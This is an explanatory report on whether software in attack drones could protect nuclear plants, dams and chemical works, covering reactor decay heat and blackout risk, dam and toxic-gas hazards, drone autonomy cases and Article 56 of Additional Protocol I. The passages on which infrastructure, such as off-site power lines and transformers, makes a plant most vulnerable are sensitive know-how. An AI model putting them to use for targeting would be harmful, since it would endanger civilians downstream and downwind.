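# Autonomous weapons and the protection of nuclear plants, dams and chemical works in war

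## How dangerous installations fail and what makes a drone autonomous

Damage to a nuclear power plant, dam or chemical works can kill people many kilometres away. International humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought, gives some of these civilian installations special protection. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, restricts attacks on "works containing dangerous forces". The article covers dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations, but not chemical works.

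Over the past decade, weapons have hit or landed near nuclear plants, dams and chemical works in Syria, Ukraine, Russia, Sudan and the Gulf, and in more recent incidents the weapon has usually been a drone. Many drones now carry software that steers them in the last seconds of flight, and a few carry software that picks the target. Engineers, lawyers and diplomats have therefore asked whether the prohibition on attacking these sites could be built into the drone, perhaps as a line on a stored map or a camera trained to recognise a cooling tower. The answer depends on what a drone would have to avoid hitting, which is often not the building people picture, and on whether a person or software chooses the point of impact.

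### Reactors, fuel pools and casks

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Its operators can stop the splitting within seconds by dropping control rods into the core, but the rods cannot stop the radioactive fragments of the split atoms from releasing heat as they decay. A US Energy Department handbook, reproduced in Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, puts this decay heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2% an hour later and 1% after a day. The European Nuclear Society's *Residual heat* gives about 5% for the first seconds. The exact figure depends on how long the reactor had been running and at what power. The engineer Touran (2011) points out that in a plant with 3,000 megawatts of thermal power, 1% is still 30 megawatts.

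Water carries the heat away, and in most plants electric pumps move the water. A plant that has shut down makes no electricity, so it draws power from the grid. If the power lines fail, diesel generators start up. If the diesels also stop, the plant is in a station blackout. Batteries keep some instruments running for a few hours. The water heats up and boils, its level drops, and the fuel is left surrounded by steam. The metal tubes around the fuel react with the steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat, and the fuel starts to melt.

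Fukushima Daiichi in Japan went through this sequence in March 2011. Its three operating reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but the earthquake also cut the grid connection. The tsunami then flooded the generators, and all three cores melted. The containments, the heavy shells around each reactor that hold in pressure and radioactive material, were intact when the cooling failed.

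A cut power line can matter more than a hit on the containment dome. A small drone carries a few kilograms of explosive and is unlikely to get through the dome, but transmission lines run for many kilometres across open country, and no plant operator can armour them. World Nuclear News' *Military action near nuclear plants puts external power needs in spotlight* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, expects a further look at how external lines are laid out, because designers did not always plan for frequent loss of outside power. He did not think the safety standards needed a big overhaul.

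How long a reactor can go without power before its fuel overheats depends mostly on how long ago it was shut down. At Fukushima the first core began to melt within hours. The European Nuclear Society estimates that after three years of decay, fuel gives off only about 2 kilowatts of heat per tonne. Assuming a round 100 tonnes for a large core, that is 200 kilowatts, compared with the 30,000 kilowatts that Touran's reactor gives off a day after shutdown.

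The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, under Russian military control since March 2022, shows how a shut-down plant can go longer without power than a running one. Its six reactors stopped generating years ago. In late August 2026 it was running on diesel generators, and Grossi warned of a station blackout within about ten days unless someone restored the power or brought more fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators*. The Dutch nuclear regulator then estimated, in ANVS's *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026), that even a total loss of power would take roughly three weeks to cause an accident, giving crews time to repair lines, refuel generators or pump water in. Fuel at the plant could still melt in a complete blackout if nobody restored the power in time, according to the IAEA, as reported by UN News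 (2025).

Spent fuel is a separate hazard. Fuel removed from a reactor goes into a deep pool of water, which cools it and shields people from its radiation. Pools also need pumps, but they usually hold a lot of water relative to the heat of the fuel, so if the pumps stop, the water takes days or weeks to evaporate and expose the fuel. A leak would shorten that time considerably. After some years operators can move the fuel into dry storage, in sealed casks of steel and concrete that stand in the open or in a simple building. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires that such casks shed their heat without any active cooling system, so a power cut does not affect them. Direct physical damage to a cask would likely cause local contamination rather than a meltdown. Legal protection does not closely match these differences in hazard. Vassileva (2024), in *Dirty Warfare*, reads the treaty's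 phrase "nuclear electrical generating stations" as covering power reactors but not spent-fuel storage facilities.

### Water and gas

The danger from a dam is the water behind it, which an attacker can release without demolishing the wall. Water that runs over or through an earth or rock embankment carries material away, which widens the gap and lets through more water, so a leak can become a torrent in hours. Concrete dams tend to fail more abruptly. Operators keep the water at a safe level by opening gates and spillways, which requires electricity, working machinery and staff on site, so a hit on the control room can endanger a dam even if the wall is sound. The flood is deepest and fastest just downstream, and the death toll depends heavily on how full the reservoir was, how much warning people had and whether the wave causes another dam further down to fail. When British bombers breached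 the Möhne and Eder dams in Germany in May 1943, the water killed about 1,600 people, many of them forced labourers. A breach also does lasting damage, as towns lose drinking water, farms lose irrigation and power stations may lose their cooling supply.

Accidents at chemical works give people far less time to react. Ammonia, used mainly for fertiliser, and chlorine, used to treat water and make plastics, are gases at ordinary temperatures, but companies chill or pressurise them to store them as liquids. If a tank or pipe breaks, the liquid boils off into several hundred times its volume of gas. Chlorine is about two and a half times as heavy as air, so it spreads along the ground and collects in basements and hollows. Ammonia is lighter than air, but the cold mist from a large spill can stay near the ground at first. Both gases burn the eyes and airways, and at high concentrations they cause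 the lungs to fill with fluid. Chlorine from one ruptured rail car killed nine people in Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005, and a burst ammonia tanker killed more than a hundred at a factory in Dakar in 1992. Wind and temperature determine where the cloud goes. People who shelter indoors early generally fare much better than those caught outside, so warning systems are as important here as they are below a dam.

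### Who or what picks the point of impact

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence, and a landmine qualifies. A drone that can fly itself for hundreds of kilometres does not qualify on that basis alone, nor does one that only locks on to a target someone has already defined. The ICRC also objects to describing machines as making decisions, since a person always decides to launch.

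A person steers a piloted drone all the way to its target by watching a video feed. Most of these drones use a radio link, which the other side can jam, and a drone that loses its link may crash, drift or carry on in whatever direction it was heading. Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming by unspooling a thin cable behind them. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, judges that Russian developers probably turned to cable because it gave them an edge without having to wait for machine vision to mature. The cable adds weight and reduces payload and endurance. It also matters for blame, because radio jamming cannot disturb the pilot's picture. If a fibre-optic drone hits a transformer at a nuclear plant, the pilot either meant to hit it or mistook it for something else, unless the cable snapped.

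**Drones flying to fixed coordinates.** Most long-range one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on their targets, fly to coordinates that a planner enters before launch, perhaps hours earlier. In the simplest models, nothing on board checks what is there. A protected site is hit on purpose if a planner entered its position, or by mistake if the coordinates were wrong or the drone drifted off course. Interference is a bigger worry than for a drone controlled through a cable, because the defender may block or falsify the satellite navigation signal (jamming and spoofing) or shoot the drone down as it passes over a protected site.

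Developers are trying to make such drones find targets with their own cameras. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a test in which a reconnaissance aircraft photographed a car and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which then used its own camera to find the same car. Light rain blurred the lens, and the drone strayed off course for some 20 minutes before correcting itself. Such an error matters little on a test range, but the reporter saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its deep-strike drones choose their own targets, because they spend so long over Russian cities.

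**Terminal guidance** lets a pilot choose a target by marking it on the screen. Software then steers the drone through the final approach, even after jamming has cut the link. According to the newsletter Trench Art, Ukrainian forces began using it on a large scale in short-range drones in 2025 and in longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. One Ukrainian supplier told the Kyiv Independent that a brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% with its module, but this is an early figure from a seller and covers a single unit.

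The main Russian example is the Molniya, a cheap foam-and-plywood aircraft. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports about 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025 alone. In the standard model, the tracking software does not identify its target but follows a moving patch that stands out against the background. This makes the software cheap and robust, but if the lock slipped from a truck to a tank of chlorine, it could not tell the difference. Because the drone no longer needs the pilot's link at this stage, jamming does not stop it, but a pilot who has lost the link and notices a mistake cannot call it off.

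Drones that select their own targets exist, though the evidence for each case needs care. CSIS judges that Russia has probably fielded one, the V2U, which searches for targets with a camera and an onboard computer. V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem, so no pilot could have steered them. CSIS also describes seven V2Us in May 2025 that left their planned mission when they found a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. That case is weaker evidence of autonomy, because V2Us recovered in the following two months still carried modems and a human could have intervened.

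A better-documented strike came on 6 July 2026 in the city of Zaporizhzhia, not at the nuclear plant of the same name. A Molniya with an Nvidia minicomputer and no antennas flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and killed three people. Kramer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the operators had programmed the drone to reach that station, leaving the software to choose what to strike there, most likely the propane tanks. This account rests on Ukrainian officials and outside drone experts, who said they could read the stored terrain images and list of target types because the module was unencrypted. Nvidia confirmed only what the hardware was. Ukraine has tested self-targeting systems too. In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal, the researcher Gerald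 Mako discusses a Ukrainian developer's claim that ten drones killed Russian soldiers without human input near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim.

The petrol station case matters for reactors and chemical works because the software was looking for propane tanks. A camera model that can find propane tanks in order to hit them is technically close to one that could find ammonia tanks in order to avoid them, and the people who train it decide which it will be. Error is also a serious possibility. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that the systems she had seen could tell a tank from a person but could not reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. Such a drone has no radio link to jam, but decoys, camouflage and bad weather can mislead its camera.

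Some AI software sifts images and other intelligence and recommends targets to people, for any kind of weapon. The ICRC leaves it outside its definition of autonomous weapons because a person still approves each attack. The software could recommend a protected site because a record is out of date or, as the ICRC warns in its *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain*, because an opponent has tampered with the data. It is disputed whether the approving officer would catch the mistake. The academics Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey argue in Asia Times that these tools already shape how people perceive targets and risks, so approval may be a weaker safeguard than it appears on paper.

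### Why the kind of drone limits a software remedy

Most of the drones that have struck or come down near reactors, dams and chemical works were piloted remotely or sent to coordinates, as far as anyone outside the launching side can tell. A Ukrainian drone programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes current capabilities as "task-level autonomy", meaning help with tracking, navigation and the final approach. Makers have also overstated their products. When the Russian firm ZALA Aero said its Lancet drone had hit fast sea drones, Ukrainian specialists who studied a video of one such strike told CSIS that the flight path looked like a person was steering.

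Software that recognises a dam and blocks an attack on it can work only on drones whose software helps select the target. It would not stop a drone that a pilot steers over a cable, or one that flies to preset coordinates without sensing what is there. A geofence, a boundary stored in the navigation system, could in principle stop any drone that can determine its own position, whoever is steering, but it fails when jamming or spoofing corrupts that position. Both safeguards depend on the attacker installing them and leaving them switched on, so they can realistically prevent accidental hits and perhaps some hits by stray drones, but not deliberate attacks, for which a commander can order a drone without them.

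## Article 56 and the other rules that protect works containing dangerous forces

Before 1977 no treaty rule dealt specifically with attacks on dams or nuclear plants. The ICRC proposed one in the 1950s, but governments did not adopt it because, according to Michael Schmitt's *Attacking Dams* (Lieber Institute, 2022), they thought immunity agreements for dams impractical, especially in the middle of a war. The ICRC tried again at the conference of 1974 to 1977 that negotiated the Additional Protocols, with a draft that banned attacks in all circumstances. *Droit international humanitaire et centrales nucléaires* (Boron, Gouin and Sauvourel, 2023) reports that North Vietnam's representatives led the states that wanted a complete ban, while the United States proposed that an attack should stay lawful if it offered a clear military advantage and the civilian harm was not out of proportion to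 it. Article 56 is a compromise that is stricter than ordinary targeting law, but it applies only above a certain level of danger and has exceptions.

### The ban and its trigger

Under ordinary targeting law, an army may not attack a civilian object, but a dam or power station can become a military objective, which it may attack. In 1951, US Navy aircraft struck the Hwachon dam because North Korea could flood the valley in front of United Nations forces, or shut the gates to lower the river so that its own troops could cross. The rule of proportionality still forbids an attack on a military objective if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, so a large enough advantage can justify a great deal of harm.

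Paragraph 1 of Article 56 prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations, "even where these objects are military objectives", if the attack may release the water or radiation and so cause "severe losses among the civilian population". Suppose a general expects that breaching a dam would drown several hundred villagers and also stop an armoured offensive. Under the proportionality rule, lawyers could argue over whether several hundred deaths are excessive compared with the military advantage. Under Article 56, the size of the offensive is irrelevant, because severe civilian losses are enough to forbid the attack.

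For this reason, the ICRC's legal advisers Zeith and Giorgou warn in *Dangerous forces* against equating the two rules. Anne Dienelt of the University of Hamburg reads the article less strictly. In *How Are Nuclear Power Plants Protected by Law During War?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2022), she wrote that a nuclear plant can be a lawful target if the military advantage outweighs the danger and damage. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 1, which does not mention military advantage. The two readings differ less in practice, since Dienelt also finds it difficult to imagine an advantage that would outweigh a radioactive release.

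Commentators disagree about how likely a release must be for Article 56 to apply. The proportionality rule covers harm that "may be expected", whereas Article 56 requires only that an attack "may cause" a release. Schmitt cites a commentary by three lawyers who attended the conference, which says the drafters preferred "may" to "is likely" to cover every objectively foreseeable release, even an improbable one. He still thinks that counting any possibility at all would be too broad. Zeith and Giorgou argue that an attacker should assume a strike on or near a nuclear plant carries the risk unless there is good reason to conclude that it cannot cause a release or severe losses. Boron and colleagues reach a similar result by asking what a reasonable commander knows. In their view, few commanders understand how a reactor works, so commanders should treat a wide range of attacks as dangerous, and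 probably only light weapons used far from the sensitive parts of a plant would fall below the threshold.

This matters a great deal for small drones. A few kilograms of explosive on an office roof at the edge of a plant might well fall outside Article 56 on any of these readings. The same charge on the transformer that feeds the cooling pumps could lead to a release, and whether that release is foreseeable depends on whether the backup diesel generators work and the other power lines are live. Zeith and Giorgou include the plant's off-site power, its staffing and any existing damage among the facts an attacker should consider. An identical strike could therefore be lawful under Article 56 one month and unlawful the next.

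The civilian losses must be severe and must result from the release. The ICRC's commentary explains "severe" as important or heavy, and otherwise leaves the judgment to common sense, based on facts such as the terrain and how near people live. The deaths caused by the breaches of the Möhne and Eder dams easily qualify, while those from breaching a dam in an empty valley may not. If bombs kill civilians on a dam without breaching it, those deaths do not count towards the threshold. In Schmitt's reading, damage to property downstream does not count either, so a flood that ruined a thousand farms after everyone had left would not trigger the special rule. For nuclear plants, Zeith and Giorgou argue that the count should include people who fall ill and die years later from exposure or contaminated food.

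The ban also covers other military objectives "at or in the vicinity of" the protected works, on the same conditions. Without this rule, an attacker could shell a plant and say the target was a gun position beside it. The treaty does not specify a distance for "vicinity".

Article 56 applies only to attacks, which in IHL means violence against the enemy, so it does not cover some dangerous acts. A state that blows up its own dam to flood an invader's route does not breach it. Neither does a covert operation that shuts down a reactor without violence, which Dienelt suggests is possible when the reactor is adequately cooled. Boron and colleagues add that the special protection does not extend to the surrounding electricity network unless it is part of the plant. A substation could still come under the vicinity clause if it were a military objective close to the plant and its loss might lead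 to a release, but the clause would be a poor fit for a pylon 40 kilometres away, even if the plant's pumps depended on it.

Article 56 also does not cover most accidents, because it prohibits making a protected work the object of attack. If a planner aims a drone at an oil depot and jamming sends it into a reactor building, the object of the attack was the depot, and the planner has probably not breached Article 56 unless the depot stood in the plant's vicinity. Article 57, on precautions, would apply.

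### When the protection ends

Under paragraph 2, a dam, dyke, nuclear plant or nearby military objective loses its special protection only if it is used in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A dam or dyke must also be used for something other than its normal function. The ICRC's example is a road along the top of a dam that becomes an essential route for troops. For a nuclear plant, the only support that counts is electric power. For other military objectives nearby, any kind of support can count if it meets the shared conditions.

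Parking armoured vehicles in a turbine hall does not make the reactor a lawful target, because a nuclear plant can lose its protection under Article 56 only through the electricity it supplies to military operations. The vehicles themselves may become lawful targets if they give regular, significant and direct support to operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Even then, paragraph 3 requires the attacker to take "all practical precautions" to avoid a release of dangerous forces.

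A plant that generates no electricity, such as Zaporizhzhia, cannot meet the electricity condition. Boron and colleagues argue that such a plant keeps its special protection during a temporary shutdown because it still contains fuel and its function has not changed. If they are right, the exception cannot remove that protection while the plant is shut down.

When a plant is generating power, the dispute is over what counts as "direct" support. Zeith and Giorgou, following the ICRC's commentary, hold that neither feeding a national grid from which the army also draws nor supplying arms factories is direct support. "Regular" excludes occasional supply, and "significant" requires a real effect on operations. Dienelt, writing days after Russian troops seized Zaporizhzhia, argued that Ukraine's plants gave regular and direct support because they supplied both civilians and the armed forces, and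 that only the significance of that support was open to question. Most of the world's reactors feed a shared grid, so on Dienelt's reading nearly all of them would meet two of the tests for losing protection in any war, which is a good reason to prefer the ICRC's reading.

The "only feasible way" test is hard to apply to nuclear plants because attacking the power lines instead can also endanger the reactor. Zeith and Giorgou suggest that an attacker should first give a warning with a deadline, as the law requires before an attack on a hospital that the enemy is misusing. If that fails, the attacker may be able to cut the electricity further down the network. Dienelt also names power lines and transformers as the less harmful targets. But the lines that carry a plant's output often also bring in the power for its pumps. Zeith and Giorgou accept that cutting the electricity is "not without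 risk" and advise against weapons that endanger the lines feeding the plant itself. Attacking a substation close to the military user, well away from the plant, would be less risky than cutting the lines at the plant's fence.

The ICRC's commentary adds that only the highest levels of command should decide that a site has lost its protection.

### Guards, reprisals and the war crime

Paragraph 5 obliges each side to "endeavour to avoid" placing military objectives near the protected works, which is weaker than a ban. Installations whose sole purpose is to defend the site are exempt, and the enemy may not attack them as long as they act only in defence and carry only weapons suited to it. The ICRC's commentary accepts anti-aircraft guns at a plant if the crew fires only at aircraft coming to attack it and lets aircraft bound for other targets pass. It acknowledges that crews would find this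 hard to judge. This must be even harder with long-range drones, since a drone on its way to a refinery looks the same on radar as one on its way to the plant. Wreckage from a successful interception may also fall on the plant.

Paragraph 4 prohibits reprisals, meaning unlawful acts that one side commits to force the other to stop its own violations. For example, Ukraine could not lawfully hit a Russian nuclear plant in retaliation for a Russian strike on a Ukrainian one. The remaining paragraphs, which are mostly optional, urge the parties to conclude further agreements and let them mark sites with a sign of three orange circles.

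Article 85 of the Protocol makes some breaches war crimes, and proportionality becomes relevant again here. The attack must be wilful, violate the Protocol and cause death or serious injury. The attacker must also have launched it knowing that it would cause excessive loss of life, injury to civilians or damage to civilian objects. Schmitt describes a violation of Article 56 as a grave breach without listing these conditions. A commander who orders a strike that "may" release radiation breaks Article 56 at once, but to convict that commander, a prosecutor would have to prove that the commander knew the harm would be excessive and that the strike killed or seriously injured someone.

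The statute of the International Criminal Court has no separate crime of attacking dams or reactors. Boron and colleagues point to its general provision on attacks that the perpetrator knows will cause clearly excessive harm. The court can apply this provision to crimes on Ukrainian territory whatever the nationality of the accused, because Ukraine accepted its jurisdiction. If a drone drifted off course or a pilot misread a screen, the charge would probably fail because the provision requires knowledge.

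### The rules that apply alongside Article 56

Article 56 governs international wars. For civil wars, Article 15 of Additional Protocol II repeats the ban on attacking the three kinds of works in the same words, but without an exception for works that support military operations. This makes it the stricter rule for the works themselves. Schmitt finds this odd, because states usually accept fewer limits on how they fight rebels than on how they fight each other, but the ICRC's commentary confirms that the drafters intended to leave the exception out. Article 15 does not protect guards or nearby military objectives, however. It also applies only if the rebels control enough territory to sustain military operations, so it would not apply if an armed group merely seized a dam for a week.

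Customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, applies alongside both treaties. Rule 42 of the ICRC's study of custom requires "particular care" in any attack on these works or on installations near them, to avoid releasing dangerous forces and causing severe civilian losses. This is much weaker than Article 56 because it allows for an attack to go ahead. In the first part of *Attacking Dams* (2022), Schmitt notes that the ICRC itself does not present the treaty ban as custom.

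An example from the Vietnam War, which Schmitt takes from the military lawyer Hays Parks, shows how an attacker can take care under the ordinary rules. North Vietnam had placed anti-aircraft guns on the earth dykes around Hanoi and Haiphong. US officials concluded that ordinary bombs would breach the dykes and probably kill several hundred thousand civilians, which would be out of proportion to the military gain from destroying the guns. President Nixon eventually approved the strikes on condition that the aircraft used only anti-personnel bombs, which could silence the guns without seriously damaging the dykes. Article 56 did not yet exist, but this choice of weapon would have satisfied it too, because the ban does not cover an attack that cannot breach the dyke.

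Articles 57 and 58 of Protocol I require both sides to take precautions, and they apply to every target. Under Article 57 an attacker must verify what the target is, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible, and cancel the attack if the expected harm turns out to be excessive. That harm includes indirect effects. Boron and colleagues mention hospitals without power and homes without heating in a Ukrainian winter, neither of which counts under Article 56. Article 58 applies to the side that controls the site. Zeith and Giorgou take its duty of care to include keeping backup generators working, letting staff reach the plant and work without coercion, and setting up warning systems for people nearby, including those on the enemy's side of the line if possible. If the plant cannot run safely, its controller should shut it down.

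Article 55 prohibits attacks that an attacker can expect to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment and so endanger the health or survival of the population. It has no exception for military necessity.

### States outside the treaty

Article 56 binds a state only in a war against another state that has joined the Protocol. Russia and Ukraine have both joined, and Dienelt notes that neither made a reservation to the article. But Britain declared in 1998 that it could not undertake to give such works absolute protection and that only a high level of command would authorise a direct attack. France made a similar declaration in 2001.

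The United States has signed but not ratified the Protocol, and neither Israel nor Iran is a party, so Article 56 did not apply to their strikes on one another. These included the Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, which *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) discusses. A Gulf state that has joined, such as the United Arab Emirates, cannot rely on the article against Iran either. All of these states are still bound by the customary rules on targeting, and an expert FAQ in the online law journal Just Security explains that those rules apply in full to the fighting between the United States, Israel and Iran.

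The United States deliberately objects to Article 56. Michael Matheson, then a senior State Department lawyer, said in 1987 that the military expected many situations in an international war where it would be important to destroy parts of a power grid, including a nuclear or hydroelectric station. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual keeps that position. Section 5.13, as Schmitt quotes it, treats an attack on such works as "permissible so long as it is conducted in accordance with other applicable rules". Under the manual, extra precautions, such as timing a strike for weather that limits the spread of dangerous material, "may be appropriate", whereas the ICRC's Rule 42 makes care mandatory. Schmitt thinks the ICRC has the better view of the law, but he doubts that the difference would often decide a case, since reasonable care near a reactor already has to take account of what is inside it.

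The Manual gives American forces a broader list of sensitive sites than Article 56 does, but a weaker rule for protecting them. It covers any installation that contains dangerous forces, such as a factory for weapons of mass destruction.

The Pentagon revised the Manual in July 2023, mainly on a different point. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), the new text presumes that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. An older passage, to which the Washington think tank NPEC had drawn attention, said there was no presumption of civilian status for objects. The change helps power stations less than it might, because the Manual also says these are generally important enough to a state's wartime needs to be military objectives in some circumstances. *Trump’s Strait Threat and the Law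 of Armed Conflict* (2026), published on Military.com, stresses that treating a plant as a military objective still requires evidence about that particular plant, for instance that it powers air defences or missile production.

Some American writers would accept the treaty's limits for military reasons. *A Case for Military Proportionality*, published by the US Army War College, points out that contamination, floods and mass evacuations hamper the attacker's own troops.

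### Chemical works, research reactors and fuel stores

Early drafts of Article 56 had an open-ended list of protected works. Boron and colleagues found that states agreed to substantive prohibitions only after they had limited the list to three types of works. Several governments asked unsuccessfully for oil storage to be included. Refineries and chemical plants are outside the article for the same reason.

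Article 56 does not cover an ammonia works, whose product goes into both fertiliser and explosives. Nobody may attack the works while it is a civilian object. Once it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage, an attacker who takes precautions may strike it if the expected civilian harm, including harm from the toxic cloud, is not excessive compared with that advantage. No fixed number of civilian deaths rules out the attack by itself. The ICRC recommends that states also apply the rules on dangerous forces to chemical plants and refineries, but this is not binding. Article 55 might stop the worst cases, but it requires environmental damage that is widespread, long-term and severe, and a chlorine cloud that kills a thousand people and disperses by evening would hardly count as long-term damage.

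Nuclear sites that do not generate electricity have the same problem. The Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* reads "nuclear electrical generating stations" as excluding them, and Boron and colleagues list research reactors, waste stores and decommissioned plants. They give the example of Chernobyl, which stopped generating electricity in 2000 but still has a ruined reactor under its shelter. Spent fuel is harder to classify. A spent-fuel store on its own site is outside the article, as Vassileva also concluded, but a cooling pool inside a working power station may not be. Zeith and Giorgou treat damage to spent-fuel tanks as one way an attack on a plant could release radiation.

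The Pelindaba Treaty, which created Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone and took effect in 2009, protects nuclear sites much more broadly than Article 56. Its parties may not carry out, assist or encourage an armed attack on nuclear installations in the zone, including research reactors, fuel plants and separate stores. The ban applies however few civilian losses an attack would cause, and even if the installation supports military operations. It binds only the African states that have joined, and Africa has one working nuclear power station, Koeberg in South Africa. India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every year.

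### Absolute protection or protection graded by hazard

Lawyers who agree on the text of Article 56 still disagree about whether it is a strong rule. Boron and colleagues, who had all worked on the law of armed conflict at the French defence ministry and wrote in a personal capacity, think it protects power plants more absolutely than it appears to. In their view, the threshold is low, the vicinity clause closes an obvious loophole, and the conditions of the exception will almost never be met together. Even if Article 56 did not apply, they argue, the duty of precaution and Article 55 would forbid nearly every attack. To their knowledge, neither Russia nor Ukraine had tried to justify strikes on the Zaporizhzhia plant by invoking the exception. This supports their view only in part. It suggests that neither government thinks it could win the legal argument, but a government that denies a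 strike or blames the other side for it does not need an exception.

Janakan Muthukumar, a doctoral researcher at Carleton University in Canada, is less confident. In Völkerrechtsblog's *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (2026) he calls the exception "too pliable if read loosely" and the coverage too narrow, and proposes that states grade nuclear sites by the harm an attack could do. Operating power plants, high-risk spent-fuel pools and some reprocessing and waste sites would be in the top grade, with a strong presumption against attack. Research reactors and dry casks would stay under the ordinary rules, but attackers would have to consider the effects on any more dangerous site nearby. This grading would reflect the physical danger better than the treaty's list does, since a crowded pool of hot fuel can be more dangerous than a reactor that has been cold for years.

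At top-grade sites, Muthukumar would bar attacks on core cooling, spent-fuel cooling, containment, emergency power and the connection to off-site power unless the attacker had credible evidence for the exception and no equally effective alternative. This would cover the switchyard, whose protection under Article 56 is in doubt. Attackers should prefer reversible measures where these would be enough. Before any strike, they should record their assumptions about the hazard, how radiation could escape, the alternatives they considered and the evidence for the exception, so that others can review the decision. Muthukumar presents this as a reading of existing law that states could adopt as targeting guidance without a new treaty.

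Grading protection by hazard has a drawback that the French argument avoids. Boron and colleagues protect a plant because of what it is, whether or not it is running. Muthukumar's top grade refers to "operating" plants, so an attacker's lawyer could say that Zaporizhzhia's six reactors, shut down for years and with weeks to spare before their fuel overheats, belong in a lower grade. Muthukumar would presumably reject this, since Zaporizhzhia is his main example of how nuclear danger builds up. But any scale based on hazard invites argument about where a site belongs on it, including from those who want to attack the site. A sensible combination would keep the treaty's categories as a minimum and use the grades only to add sites and functions to them. Neither proposal adds any protection for chemical works.

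### What a map can settle and what needs judgement

In a war between two parties to the Protocol, a planner might want to send a one-way drone against a missile battery one kilometre from a working reactor. A computer with a good map can establish that the site is a nuclear power station and that the aim point is a kilometre away, but not whether that distance counts as "in the vicinity". A person has to decide that, and the answer should depend on the size of the warhead, how far the drone might miss and what lies between the battery and the plant. The computer also cannot determine whether the battery is there to defend the plant or is firing at the front. The table goes through the main legal conditions in the same way.

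| Condition | What stored data can settle | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The site is a dam, dyke or nuclear power station | Its type and position | Borderline cases, such as a closed plant or a separate fuel store |
| The target is in the vicinity | The distance to the site | How close is too close for this weapon |
| The attack may cause a release | The position of reactors, pools, switchyards and floodgates | The state of the site that day, including power, staffing, damage and water level |
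| Civilian losses would be severe | Population figures and flood models | How many deaths are severe, and whether warnings would reach people |
| The target is a military objective | Little that stays true for long | Its present contribution to military action |
| Support is regular, significant and direct | How the grid connects plants and users | How much the operations depend on that supply |
| Attack is the only feasible way | Where other lines and substations are | Whether cutting them would work, and what it would do to the plant's cooling |
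| The guards act only in defence | Nothing | What they have been firing at |
| The attack is not a reprisal | Nothing | Why the commander ordered it |

There is disagreement over whether software could ever take over the judgements in the right-hand column. The ICRC holds that the people who plan and carry out attacks must make these judgements themselves. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, replies that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify who or what must perform it, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. His argument concerns what the law permits in principle. In practice, a small drone in flight has no means of observing most of the facts in the entries on reservoir levels, plant staffing and the enemy's electricity use, however good its software.

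Software does not have to apply the exceptions for the three kinds of works that Article 56 lists, which are dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. A planner's system could refuse every aim point inside a protected site, or within a fixed margin around it, unless a senior commander lifted the block. It would sometimes refuse a lawful attack, for example on a battery that had lost its protection, but most of its errors would be on the side of sparing civilians. The main judgement would be how wide to make the margin, and people could decide that in advance.

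By contrast, the treaty allows an attacker to strike an ammonia works in some circumstances, depending on the wind, the contents of the tanks and the value of the target at that moment. A state could choose to put the works on the same blocked list, as the ICRC's recommendation implies, but an opponent with the same map would have no legal duty to do so.

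## Tabqa Dam, 2017: a no-strike list that was overridden

The United States already keeps something close to the blocked list that a planner's system would need. Its no-strike list is a military database of places that nobody may attack without special authority. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sets the rules for the list. Fifteen months after it was issued, American bombs hit the Tabqa Dam in Syria, which was on the list.

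### What the list holds and who can change it

Any American unit or agency that learns of a hospital, school or dam in a war zone is supposed to report it for the no-strike list. Allies and civilian bodies such as the State Department can also report sites. Analysts check each site, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supervises the database, and the commander for the region approves the list. If a site seems to be in danger, the command may add it before anyone has verified it.

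An entry on the no-strike list must give the country, an identification number, the site's name, its coordinates and the method used to derive them, the status of the record and a code for the site's function. People who nominate a site should also send its outline and, if they know them, the number of staff and their working hours. The required fields don't cover how full a reservoir is, whether a reactor is running or what a tank contains.

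Staff can generate a first draft of the list by searching the database for the function codes. The core codes cover nuclear power plants, dams and dykes. The instruction also sorts sites into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, includes nuclear power plants, dams and dykes whose destruction may flood civilian areas, and plants and depots that could release toxic chemicals nobody could contain. Substations and power lines for civilian use are in Category II, so the line that feeds a reactor's cooling pumps ranks below the reactor.

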